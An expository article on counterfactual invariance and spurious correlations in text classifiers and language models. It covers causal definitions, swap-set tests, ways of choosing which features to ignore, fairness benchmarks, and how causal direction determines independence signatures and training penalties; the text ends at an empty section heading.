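# Counterfactual invariance and irrelevant context in text models: definitions, tests and guarantees

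## What does it mean for a prediction not to depend on part of a text?

A text model is counterfactually invariant to a property of the text if its output would stay the same when that property changed and everything the property does not cause stayed fixed. The property might be the gender of a patient in a medical note, or the hospital where the doctor wrote it. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced this requirement to formalize a test that practitioners were already doing by hand, in which they changed a detail that should not matter and checked whether the prediction changed. Researchers have since applied the idea to reward models, which score another model's answers during training, and to language models that write free text, as well as to text classifiers.

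In one of their examples, a customer praises the "tasty Mexican food" at a restaurant. Changing "Mexican" to "Indian" changes the score from a sentiment classifier, a program that predicts whether the writer's opinion is favourable. The score should have stayed the same, because the writer likes the food equally well in both versions.

Failures of this kind are easy to produce. In July 2017 Robyn Speer built a sentiment classifier from standard parts for a ConceptNet tutorial, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. Speer used ready-made word embeddings (lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together) to train the classifier on a published lexicon of positive and negative words, then scored each sentence by averaging the scores of its words. The classifier got 95% of held-out sentiment words right, but it scored "Let's go get Italian food" at 2.04, the same sentence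 with "Chinese" at 1.41, and with "Mexican" at 0.39. Because the sentence score is an average, these differences come entirely from the one word that changed.

Six years later, Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023) described similar behaviour in a sentiment model that users had downloaded 3.7 million times in a month. The model rated Indian food positive with a score of 0.863 and Polish food negative with a score of 0.987. The post counts this as an error because sentiment analysis should recover the feeling the writer intended, and a person who proposes a Polish dinner is not expressing a negative feeling. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger version of the test on four families of language models. It took social media sentences in nine Asian languages, put Asian or Western names, dishes and places into the same slot, and asked the models for the sentiment. Different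 model families linked the cultures to different sentiments.

### Interventions and counterfactual texts

Changing one word in a review is a crude way to change the restaurant's cuisine, because reviewers' adjectives also vary with cuisine. In *Othering and Low Status Framing of Immigrant Cuisines in US Restaurant Reviews*, Luo, Gligorić and Jurafsky (2023) analysed 2.1 million Yelp reviews and found that reviewers were more likely to describe Asian and Latin American restaurants than European ones as cheap or dirty, even after controlling for price. Reviewers also used "homemade" and "rustic" more for European food, and "exotic" and "traditional" more for Asian food. Had our customer eaten at an Indian restaurant, the review might have differed in its dishes, adjectives and comparisons. A one-word edit changes none of these, so we need to define what "the same review, but of an Indian restaurant"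 means.

Causal models supply one. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) writes each equation as X_j := f_j(Pa(X_j), N_j), where Pa(X_j) are the direct causes ("parents") of X_j and the noise terms N_j are independent of one another. For the review, let Z be the cuisine, Y the writer's opinion of the meal and X the text. Then X := g(Z, Y, N), where N covers everything else that shaped the wording, such as the writer's vocabulary and patience. The sign := means that the effect runs one way, so changing the cuisine changes the text, but editing the text doesn't change the cuisine.

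An intervention, written do(Z = z), replaces the equation for Z with the constant z and leaves the other equations and all the noise unchanged. The resulting text is the potential outcome X(z), or counterfactual text. For example, X(Indian) is the review that the same customer, in the same mood and with the same writing style, would have written about an Indian restaurant. Anything the cuisine affects changes with it, so if the cuisine changed the writer's opinion, X(Indian) would reflect the new opinion.

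*Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) describes the three steps for computing the counterfactual of an existing text. Abduction infers the probable hidden causes from the text, action sets Z to its new value, and prediction runs the equations forward with the inferred causes. In the paper's example, a model must predict how helpful a product review is while ignoring whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and write positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. The rest are sarcastic and write positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like.

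Suppose a review is positive. If liking and disliking are equally common, there is a 90% chance that a straightforward admirer wrote it, in which case the "dislike" version has a negative tone. There is a 10% chance that a sarcastic critic wrote it, in which case the "like" version is neutral. One text can therefore have several counterfactual texts, and an invariant model must make the same prediction for all of them.

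### Why a classifier uses the cuisine at all

A sentiment classifier can learn to associate Mexican food with negative opinions from data in which cuisine and opinion are correlated, even though neither causes the other.

One such reason is confounding, where Z and Y share a cause (Z ← U → Y). Wealthy neighbourhoods might have more French restaurants and also more generous reviewers, so the neighbourhood U would link cuisine to ratings. The other is selection, where Z and Y both affect which cases enter the data (Z → S ← Y, with only the cases where S = 1 kept). Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews, which includes most romantic comedies but only excellent horror films. Similarly, if only the best Indian restaurants in a town collected 100 reviews while ordinary Mexican ones did so easily, Indian food would look better liked in the data than it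 is in the town.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contains a small numerical model of the result, with pizza and sushi in place of the cuisines. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive. Swapping one dish for the other would not change any reviewer's opinion, yet the dish name alone predicts the opinion correctly 80% of the time. Training a classifier only for accuracy therefore encourages it to use the dish name.

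Statisticians call the absence of such an association independence. Y ⊥ Z means that knowing the cuisine gives no information about the opinion. Conditional independence, as in f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, means that among reviews with the same true opinion, the classifier's predictions have the same distribution for every cuisine. Both kinds of independence describe frequencies in data that someone could collect, whereas counterfactual invariance involves reviews that nobody wrote, such as X(Indian). An invariant predictor must still show a particular independence in ordinary data, called its independence signature, which depends on the causal graph.

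### The definition, and why one output cannot violate it

In the definition of Veitch and colleagues, a predictor f has counterfactual invariance to the attribute Z when, for every pair of values z and z′ that Z can take,

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost everywhere.

"Almost everywhere" allows exceptions that together have probability zero. For the restaurant review, the classifier must return the same score whichever cuisine the intervention assigns.

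The equality must hold for each review. Suppose changing the cuisine from Mexican to Indian raises a classifier's score by 0.2 on half of all reviews and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half. Its average score stays the same, but it violates the definition on every review. Fawkes and Evans also examine a weaker version of the definition that compares distributions. The condition concerns only the predictor, so a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every text satisfies it but is useless. A classifier therefore needs to be accurate as well as invariant.

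No single output can break the rule. If the classifier gives a low score to a review of an Indian restaurant, the score may be right, or it may be wrong for a reason unrelated to the cuisine. To detect a violation, we have to run the classifier again on the counterfactual text and compare the two scores.

Computer security researchers had already studied a similar requirement called noninterference, under which commands from users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, pointed out that one execution of a system is not enough to check this policy, because whether that execution is acceptable depends on what happens in another execution with the high-clearance commands deleted. They called requirements on whole sets of executions hyperproperties. A 2-safety property is a requirement that two finite executions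 are enough to refute. Invariance has the same form if we treat the cuisine as the secret and the score as the public output.

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference with a bank's credit model in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*. A single run can break the rule "A person with no income should be denied a loan", but it takes two to break the rule that a drop in income must never turn a refusal into an approval. They place in the same class as the second rule the requirement that changing a defendant's race should not change the predicted risk of reoffending. Boetius and Leue (2023) write in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that two inputs form a counterexample to such a requirement "only in pair".

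A log of every score a classifier has produced can reveal a violation only if it contains both members of a pair. High accuracy on a test set is not evidence of invariance either, if each review appears with only one cuisine. Verification tools built for single runs need an extra step called self-composition, which *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies to neural networks. This step joins two copies of the network, feeds x to one and x′ to the other, and expresses the requirement as a condition on the joint output.

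Language models that sample their answers complicate the comparison further, because the same prompt can produce two different replies. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore require the answers' conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone to have approximately the same distribution under both prompts, while allowing names and pronouns to differ. A single pair of different answers is then only weak evidence that a model fails this requirement, so an evaluator needs repeated samples from each prompt.

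### Three demands that sound alike

"The cuisine should not matter" can mean at least three things, and a model may satisfy one of them while failing another.

The first is invariance to a latent attribute, an unobserved property that affects the text in many places. Veitch and colleagues' definition requires this kind of invariance. Which changes to the text it covers depends on a causal model, and people can disagree about the model. For example, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, ask what should happen when an editor converts a text from American to British English. "Colors" plainly becomes "colours", but whether "congress" becomes "parliament" depends on whether the locale also affects the subject matter.

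A second requirement uses a fixed list of interchangeable terms, called a swap set, such as {Mexican, Indian, Italian, Polish}. The prediction must satisfy f(x) = f(x′) whenever x′ results from replacing one listed term in x with another. This requires no causal model, because the list determines which texts count as equivalent. Feder and colleagues cite work on toxicity classifiers that swaps "identity terms", words that name social groups, in this way. That version of the requirement is called counterfactual token fairness.

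A classifier can pass the test on the listed words and still depend on the attribute. For example, it could ignore all four cuisine words but mark a review down for mentioning tacos. A classifier could also fail the test and still satisfy the definition of Veitch and colleagues, which places no constraint on texts of probability zero. The swap turns "the best Mexican tacos in town" into "the best Indian tacos in town", a phrase that the causal model might never generate. Even where the sentence stays natural, the edit changes more than the attribute. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes every such edit as a compound treatment, because it changes the attribute together with particular words, their frequencies and their grammar. If the score changes, any of these may be responsible.

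The third requirement is that added text not change the prediction: f(x) = f(x + c), where c is a passage that leaves the right answer unchanged. For example, our reviewer might mention a sister who lives in Mexico City. Demir and colleagues cite a finding by Kumar and colleagues that reward models change their preferences between responses when "I am a woman." precedes otherwise identical ones. These additions leave the original text intact, so there is no term to swap back.

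Someone has to specify which additions count as irrelevant before this requirement means anything. If c could be any sentence at all, adding "the food made us ill" could not change the sentiment score, and only a constant classifier would comply. Boetius and Leue describe the same problem for numerical inputs. If any two nearby inputs must receive the same class, then all inputs must, because chains of small steps connect every input to every other.

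### The model is available, the counterfactual text is not

Researchers estimating a causal effect normally can't observe one of the outcomes they need to compare. For example, a patient either takes a drug or does not, so nobody sees both outcomes for the same patient at the same time. Feder and colleagues, following the statistician Paul Holland, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

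With a text model, half of the problem disappears, because anyone with access to the classifier can run it on any string as often as they like. Given X(Indian), computing f(X(Indian)) takes a moment. But X(Indian) itself is missing, because the customer wrote one review, about one restaurant. Veitch and colleagues conclude that checking their definition on observed data is impossible.

Evaluators can try to create the missing text, and Feder and colleagues compare the usual methods. Human editors write fluently and mostly accurately, but they are expensive. Keyword replacement is cheap and works for closed classes of words such as pronouns, but it misses any word not on the list. Automatic rewriting could combine fluency with low cost, though it generally isn't based on a formal model of how the text was produced. Some edits are impossible even for a skilled editor, and Feder and colleagues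 give the example of turning a book review into a restaurant review while leaving "everything else" the same.

Researchers can avoid the difficulty by adding an artificial attribute to the text themselves. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues altered common words in product reviews according to the value of an artificial Z, for instance replacing "the" with "thexxxxx". They knew the equation that produced the alteration, so they could generate each counterfactual exactly. This allows a controlled test of a method, but the attribute is far simpler than cuisine or gender. The other two demands don't raise this problem, since an evaluator can write the swapped or lengthened text directly.

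### Four kinds of support for a claim of invariance

The claim that a model ignores the cuisine can rest on any of four things, which differ a good deal in strength.

A proof covers every member of a stated set. Boetius and Leue define a property of a neural network by a set of inputs and a set of permitted outputs. They require a verifier to be sound, meaning that it reports success only when every input in the set leads to a permitted output. Suppose a review contains one cuisine word and the swap set has twenty terms. For a deterministic classifier, exhaustive testing is then a proof for that review, because twenty runs cover every version of it. Proving the same for all possible reviews requires reasoning about the network as a whole. Either proof covers only the terms in the swap set, so it would not apply to a twenty-first cuisine or a misspelt one.

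A statistical bound holds for a stated distribution, with a stated confidence. Suppose an evaluator draws 300 review pairs independently from some source and the predicted label never flips. A model with a true flip rate of 1% would produce no flips in 300 draws slightly less than 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. The evaluator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the flip rate for that source is below 1%. This bound allows for some flips, and it no longer applies if the reviews come from a different source. Demir and colleagues describe a bound of this type, by Chaudhary and colleagues, on the probability that a language model responds without bias to counterfactual prompts. An automatic detector checks the responses for bias, so the bound applies to the detector's results, including its mistakes.

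An estimate from observational data leans on causal assumptions as well as on sampling. One could take ordinary reviews, record the restaurant's price and neighbourhood as W, and compute the average score that reviews would receive if every restaurant served cuisine z:

E[f(X(z))] = Σ_w E[f(X) | Z = z, W = w] · P(W = w).

Feder and colleagues list the assumptions needed for a step like this. Ignorability requires that W include enough of the confounders that, among restaurants with the same W, cuisine is independent of the counterfactual outcomes. Positivity requires that each cuisine have some chance of occurring at every price and in every neighbourhood. Consistency requires that "Indian" be one treatment, without hidden versions (a takeaway counter and a tasting menu, for example) that would lead to different reviews. If ignorability fails, the estimate can be wrong by any amount, and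 a larger sample makes it more precise without correcting the error. Luo and colleagues faced this problem because Yelp does not release information about its users. They repeated the analysis on 89 prolific reviewers and found similar differences among reviews by the same person, which makes reviewer characteristics a less likely explanation but does not rule out every other confounder.

Finally, training methods aim at invariance but do not guarantee it. Veitch and colleagues add a penalty that pushes a classifier towards its independence signature, which they say is "necessary but not sufficient" for invariance. Demir and colleagues train a language model on pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. One of their methods rewards the model when its answers to both prompts get equal average scores from a reward model, but two answers can get the same score and still give different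 advice. They report, based on measurements after training, that the paired answers differed less and that overall quality was preserved.

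## Which features of a text should a model ignore?

Someone has to decide that the cuisine is irrelevant before anyone can test whether a classifier ignores it. That decision determines the arrows in a causal model, the list in a swap set, and which added sentences count as harmless. Feder and colleagues make this explicit by describing an invariance test as varying a property that "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" to the label.

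Researchers often call a correlation "spurious" when they decide a model should ignore it. In statistics the word means non-causal, but *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed the field's papers and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a human would use, or caused social harm. A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense but not by some of these other criteria. For example, the brightness of the night doesn't cause tides, but the moon affects both, so a model could use brightness to predict tides fairly well.

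Language researchers have proposed more exact criteria, but these differ on whether a sentiment classifier should ignore "Titanic", "not", or both in the negative review "Titanic was not good". Suppose the review comes from a collection with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, in which 80 of the 100 reviews that mention *Titanic* are positive and 700 of the 1,000 that contain "not" are negative.

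### No word should predict the label by itself

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) treat both correlations as artefacts. They define a competency problem as a task in which p(y | x_i), the probability of a label given a single simple feature such as the presence of a word, is uniform over the labels. With two labels, this probability must be 0.5 for every word, even "amazing". A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and works out the sentiment from how the words combine.

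They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. A person draws examples from an unbiased source and, whenever the word appears with one particular label, discards the example with probability r. The other label then makes up 1/(2 − r) of the remaining examples that contain the word. The 80% for "Titanic" corresponds to r = 0.75, which is equivalent to discarding three in four negative reviews of the film. Collecting more reviews in the same way would leave the share at 80%.

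To detect an artefact, they compare the observed share p̂ with the expected share p₀ over the word's n occurrences:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

"Titanic" has a z of 6 and "not" has about 12.6. The correlation for "not" is weaker, but the word occurs ten times as often, so the evidence that its skew is real is stronger. For the same reason, larger datasets show more artefacts. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The two words with the strongest evidence of a skew towards "neither" were "for" and "to".

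A model trained on SNLI learned these skews. When its only input was a single word, it gave the associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the most skewed words than for the least skewed ones. But single words are unnatural inputs, and the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

Whether a model should ignore a feature depends on what the model is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" is a useful clue for classifying real film reviews accurately, and object to it only as a shortcut in a test of language understanding. They also admit that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is "somewhat arbitrary".

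### Uninformative features and irrelevant features

Replacing "Titanic" with the title of another film leaves the review negative, but deleting "not" makes it positive. Jacob Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance*, a reply to Gardner and colleagues, builds on this difference. Eisenstein also points out that we can easily imagine a group of reviewers who dislike pizza, but not one that uses "amazing" as an insult. The correlation between "pizza" and sentiment is therefore more likely to break on new data than the correlation between "amazing" and sentiment.

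A word can also affect the label without predicting it, the reverse of what happened in the paper's pizza and sushi example. Suppose people with a positive opinion write "was good" half the time and "was not bad" the other half, while people with a negative opinion split evenly between "was bad" and "was not good". Then "not" and "good" each appear in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. Neither word predicts the label by itself, so the data satisfy Gardner and colleagues' rule. Yet changing either word reverses the sentiment, and a classifier that ignored "not" could do no better than guess.

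Real text rarely has this balance, because people would have to negate exactly half of their statements, whatever their opinion. Dataset builders can try to create it by adding or removing examples. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data, while too much removes useful signal.

Eisenstein advises focusing on features that correlate with the label but that, under a plausible causal model, could be changed without changing the label. "Titanic" meets both conditions, and "not" meets only the first. You can't tell from the data alone whether a feature meets the second condition, and *Informativeness and Invariance* concludes that without knowledge of the task there is "no meaningful definition of spuriousness or robustness".

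### Necessary and sufficient features

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes each feature with two probabilities. Let Y(X_i = x_i) be the label a text would have if we set feature i to x_i and left the rest of the text (the context) unchanged.

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a text which has the feature and the label y would lose that label if we changed the feature:

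PN = p(Y(X_i ≠ x_i) ≠ y | X_i = x_i, context, Y = y).

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a text with neither the feature nor the label would gain the label if we added the feature:

PS = p(Y(X_i = x_i) = y | X_i ≠ x_i, context, Y ≠ y).

PN and PS are averaged over contexts. "Titanic" scores zero on both, since adding or removing the title does not change anyone's opinion. "Not" has a high PN in our review because most words that could replace it ("very", "really") would make the review positive, although "never" would not. Its PS is low across ordinary reviews. Adding "not" to "Titanic was good" makes the review negative, but adding it to "I was bored by the trailer" in a favourable review does not. If the language contained only sentences like our four-word example, "not" would also be sufficient.

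Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, which makes both words spurious. They concede this may be too strict, since context can override almost any word. The more useful distinction is between irrelevant features, with low PN and low PS, and necessary ones, with high PN and low PS. A model should ignore the irrelevant features, which roughly match what Veitch and colleagues call "purely spurious" associations. It should use the necessary ones, but only together with their context.

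| Criterion | "Titanic" | "not" | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues: predicts the label by itself | Artefact | Artefact | Rebalancing the data |
| *Informativeness and Invariance*: predicts the label but does not affect it | Ignore | Use | A different causal model |
| Joshi and colleagues: necessity and sufficiency | Irrelevant, so ignore | Necessary, so use with context | Different contexts or replacement words |

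A sentiment model should usually ignore film titles, but there are exceptions. In "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", an example from Joshi and colleagues, replacing "Titanic" with the name of a terrible film would reverse the sentiment.

How to test for a feature depends on its category. An evaluator can swap an irrelevant feature and check that the prediction stays the same. The same test would penalise a correct model for responding to "not". To find out whether a model relies on "not" alone, the evaluator has to keep the word and change the rest of the sentence, which introduces new difficulties.

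Joshi and colleagues show how much this matters with word overlap, the share of the second sentence's words that also appear in the first. They tested one model on two sets of sentence pairs with high overlap in which the second sentence did not follow from the first. The model got 93.6% right on pairs from its usual dataset and 56.2% on HANS, a set written to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS pairs also required the model to understand passives and words such as "probably", so the lower score can't be attributed to overlap alone.

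Treating a necessary feature as irrelevant also harms a model. Removing information about word overlap from a model's internal representation sharply reduced accuracy on the group of examples most affected, but removing an artificial "!!" added to the data made little difference.

### When the attribute should matter

Readers agree on what "Titanic was not good" means, so its label can determine which words matter. Questions about social groups are harder, because people may disagree about the right answer as well as about the wording. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness research has too often treated any difference between groups as bias. A model that never distinguished between groups could do well on 32 of the 37 earlier benchmarks they reviewed.

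Their own suite contains eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and alike in the other half. Four benchmarks are descriptive, with answers based on facts. One question asks whether a synagogue hiring an executive director could restrict its search to Presbyterians, to Reform Jews, or to neither. The other four benchmarks are normative, with answers that follow from a stated value. One question asks whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Many questions are rewordings of one another, and the 2,000 legal questions come from only 66 scenarios.

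Wang and colleagues compute two scores. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between the groups, and let F be the number on which it singles out a group when it should have treated both alike. Then

DiffAware = A / (number of questions where the groups differ),

CtxtAware = A / (A + F).

If a model gets 600 of the 1,000 "different" questions right and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the "same" questions, its DiffAware is 0.6 and its CtxtAware is 0.75. Random guessing gives one third on both. A model could raise its DiffAware by singling out a group in every question, so the second score is needed.

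They tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new scores. Models with better general knowledge had higher CtxtAware but not higher DiffAware. Instructions to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case and sometimes made answers less accurate. After being told to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

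One possible explanation is that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, therefore had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether group membership should matter before answering. Of the five methods they compared, this one gave the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 pairings of a model with one of the four normative benchmarks.

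However, the models' first decisions were poor. GLM-5.1 decided that group membership mattered in every question about harmful phrases but in only 3.7% of those about cultural appropriation. The correct figure was 50% for both. On two of the four benchmarks, replacing the first decision with the correct one or with its opposite barely changed the final performance. The two-step prompt raises the score, but Zhang and colleagues have not shown that it does so by improving the models' judgement about relevance.

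The scores also depend on how the questions are presented. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models the same questions with 11 formats for the answer choices, and asked for the answer either before or after the reasoning. For a typical model and benchmark, these differences in presentation accounted for about 90% of the variance in DiffAware. That figure compares the effect of presentation with random variation between repeated runs, not with differences between models. But the effect was large enough to move some models from one end of the ranking to the other. A DiffAware score from a single format is therefore weak evidence about a model.

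Wang and colleagues' normative answers also depend on values that a user may reject. In the affirmative action benchmark, for instance, the correct answer is to favour more effort to recruit an underrepresented group. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values they share and not to average across all eight.

Demir and colleagues allow for disagreement in the labels themselves. Each of their 2,582 prompt pairs, which contrast black with white or female with male, has one of three labels:

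- **Invariant** (1,737 pairs): both prompts should get the same advice in the same tone, as with cooking instructions.
- **Dependent** (379 pairs): a correct answer needs the attribute, as with a request for notable female or male filmmakers.
- **Agnostic** (466 pairs): a tailored answer and a neutral one are both reasonable, as with advice before a blind date.

One language model wrote the pairs and another labelled them, following a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts. The policy sets defaults for doubtful cases. A positively framed request counts as invariant unless there is a reason not to label it so, and a dependent label must cite the specific content that should differ, such as a health risk that varies between the groups. Opposite defaults would move pairs from one class to the other, and a model trained on those labels would learn a different boundary.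 Demir and colleagues apply their invariance training only to the pairs labelled invariant.

They write that the labels encode "contestable normative claims about when demographic context should change a response", so they plan to release the prompt pairs but not their scoring rubrics or dataset splits, to avoid presenting their judgements as ground truth. Withholding these makes it harder for others to check how much the results depend on those judgements. Their evaluation also reflects some of Wang and colleagues' values, since 848 of the 1,819 Difference Awareness questions they use come from the affirmative action benchmark.

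## How does the direction of causation change what invariance implies?

Once someone has decided which attribute a model should ignore, they can use ordinary data to check whether its predictions satisfy an independence condition that any invariant model must meet. Veitch and colleagues prove that the correct condition depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

Helpfulness votes on product reviews are causal data. A shopper reads the review X and then decides whether to vote for it, so the text causes the label Y. The unwanted attribute Z is the review's sentiment, and a model should not change its prediction when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". Star ratings of films are anti-causal data, because the reviewer forms an opinion Y and then writes the text to express it. Here Z is the film's genre. A model fails if its predicted rating changes when "Adam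 Sandler", a comedy actor, becomes "Hugh Grant", a romance actor.

### Three parts of a text

Veitch and colleagues divide the text of a review into three parts according to how each part is causally related to Y and Z. This avoids a full causal model, which would need a variable for every topic, tone and turn of phrase.

| Part of the text | Helpfulness votes (Z is sentiment) | Star ratings (Z is genre) |
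|---|---|---|
| Z-free part, X_Z^⊥: Z does not affect it | Facts about sizing | "A waste of two hours" |
| Z-only part: Z affects it, but it has no causal link to Y | Exclamation marks | "Ghost", "wedding" |
| Shared part: it has causal links to both | Extra detail that an enthusiastic reviewer adds | "Sandler", if his comedies are good and his other films bad |

In causal data, the Z-free and shared parts of the text cause Y, while in anti-causal data Y causes them. These parts need not be separate words, since one adjective can reflect both the genre and the opinion. Veitch and colleagues prove that a Z-free part exists whenever Z is discrete, and that a predictor is invariant exactly when it depends only on that part. However, the Z-free part may contain very little. Fawkes and Evans prove that if every input depends on Z, then in almost all discrete causal models the only invariant predictors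 are constant.

Y and Z can also have a non-causal association, through confounding or selection. Veitch and colleagues call the association between them purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | X_Z^⊥, Z.

The condition means that once we know the Z-free part and the attribute, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label. Helpfulness and sentiment meet this condition if readers vote only for facts that the reviewer would have included regardless of sentiment, but not if enthusiasm leads the reviewer to add details that readers vote for.

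### The independence signatures

An invariant predictor uses only the Z-free part, so its predictions have every independence that the Z-free part has.

In anti-causal data, invariance implies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Suppose fans of romantic comedies rate all films generously, so that romantic comedies have higher ratings than horror films. A predictor that uses only the words expressing the reviewer's opinion will correctly give romantic comedies higher scores on average. Among reviews with the same true rating, though, those words don't depend on the genre, so the predictions don't either. The same holds under selection, because the genre is connected to those words only through the rating.

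In causal data with confounding but no selection, counterfactual invariance implies f(X) ⊥ Z. Suppose people write more positively about books than about clothes, and book buyers also vote on reviews more readily. Positive reviews will then collect more votes. But if sentiment and product type don't affect how informative a review is, a predictor that uses only the review's information will give positive and negative reviews the same distribution of scores.

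Comparing only reviews with the same label would create an association between f(X) and Z in these data. Suppose two communities write equal numbers of reviews, and half of each community's reviews are detailed. The friendly community writes only positive reviews and votes for all of them. The strict community writes only negative reviews and votes only for detailed ones. A predictor that outputs "helpful" for every detailed review satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z, since half of the positive and half of the negative reviews are detailed. Among helpful reviews, however, all the negative ones are detailed and only half the positive ones are. This happens because the label is a collider, a variable with two causes (here, detail and community), and fixing its value makes the causes informative about each other.

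In causal data with selection but no confounding, the signature is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, provided that the association is purely spurious. If a dataset keeps only reviews that are positive or helpful, every negative review in it is helpful, so the negative reviews are more informative on average. That difference disappears among reviews with the same label. If the association were not purely spurious, conditioning on the label would make the Z-free part and the shared part dependent, because both affect whether readers vote a review helpful. The theorem gives no signature for causal data with both confounding and selection.

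| Data | Source of the association | Signature | Name in fairness research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding or selection | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | Equalized odds |
| Causal | Confounding only | f(X) ⊥ Z | Demographic parity |
| Causal, purely spurious | Selection only | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | Equalized odds |

The last column applies when Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Demographic parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same true label. By Veitch and colleagues' theorem, each criterion follows from counterfactual invariance under a different causal graph, although researchers usually treat the two as competing definitions of fairness.

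*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) identifies settings where counterfactual fairness is equivalent to one of these group measures. It is equivalent to demographic parity under measurement error, to equalized odds when selection depends on the label, and to calibration when selection depends on the predictors. Calibration requires people with the same score to have the same distribution of true labels, whatever their group. An auditor who knows the setting could sometimes test counterfactual fairness with a simple group measure. Outside such settings, a signature is still necessary but not sufficient.

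### Why the wrong condition does harm

The two signatures usually conflict. Suppose anti-causal data contain equal numbers of reviews of romantic comedies (Z = 0) and horror films (Z = 1), and Y = 1 denotes a favourable review. Let P(Y = Z) = 0.3 for both genres, so 70% of romantic comedy reviews and 30% of horror reviews are favourable. Suppose also that a perfect predictor, f(X) = Y, uses only the opinion words. It satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y because its output is constant among reviews with the same rating, but it violates f(X) ⊥ Z because it predicts favourable reviews more often for romantic comedies than for horror films.

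Enforcing f(X) ⊥ Z here would reduce accuracy. The best predictor with yes-or-no outputs that meets the condition gets 80% of the reviews right. It could, for example, equalise the positive rate at 50% by rejecting two in seven favourable reviews of romantic comedies and accepting two in seven unfavourable reviews of horror films. To do this, it has to take the genre into account, which invariance forbids.

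An invariant predictor could meet the condition only by being useless. Let a be its positive rate on favourable reviews and b its positive rate on unfavourable ones. The anti-causal signature requires these rates to be the same for both genres. Its overall positive rate is then 0.7a + 0.3b for romantic comedies and 0.3a + 0.7b for horror films. These are equal only if a = b, in which case the prediction is independent of the rating.

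### Penalties that enforce a signature

Veitch and colleagues turn each signature into a penalty on the classifier during training. They measure the difference between two sets of predictions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between probability distributions. Its square is

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are independent draws from P, b and b′ are independent draws from Q, and k scores the similarity of two predictions. If P and Q are the same, predictions are as similar across the groups as within them, and the distance is zero. For a binary Y and Z, the penalties are

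marginal = MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1)),

conditional = Σ_y MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = y), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = y)).

Training minimises the classifier's usual prediction error plus one of these penalties, weighted by λ. This requires the value of Z, or of a proxy for it, for each training text, but no counterfactual texts. The marginal penalty is for confounded causal data, and the conditional penalty is for the other cases in the theorem.

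The signatures assume that nothing else connects Z with the Z-free part of the text. Suppose Z is the reviewer's sentiment. Words such as "chapter" in book reviews belong to the Z-free part, because sentiment does not cause them. But if book reviews are more positive than other reviews, "chapter" correlates with sentiment, and the marginal penalty discourages the classifier from using it. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards more information than necessary in such cases.

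### Do the matching penalties work better?

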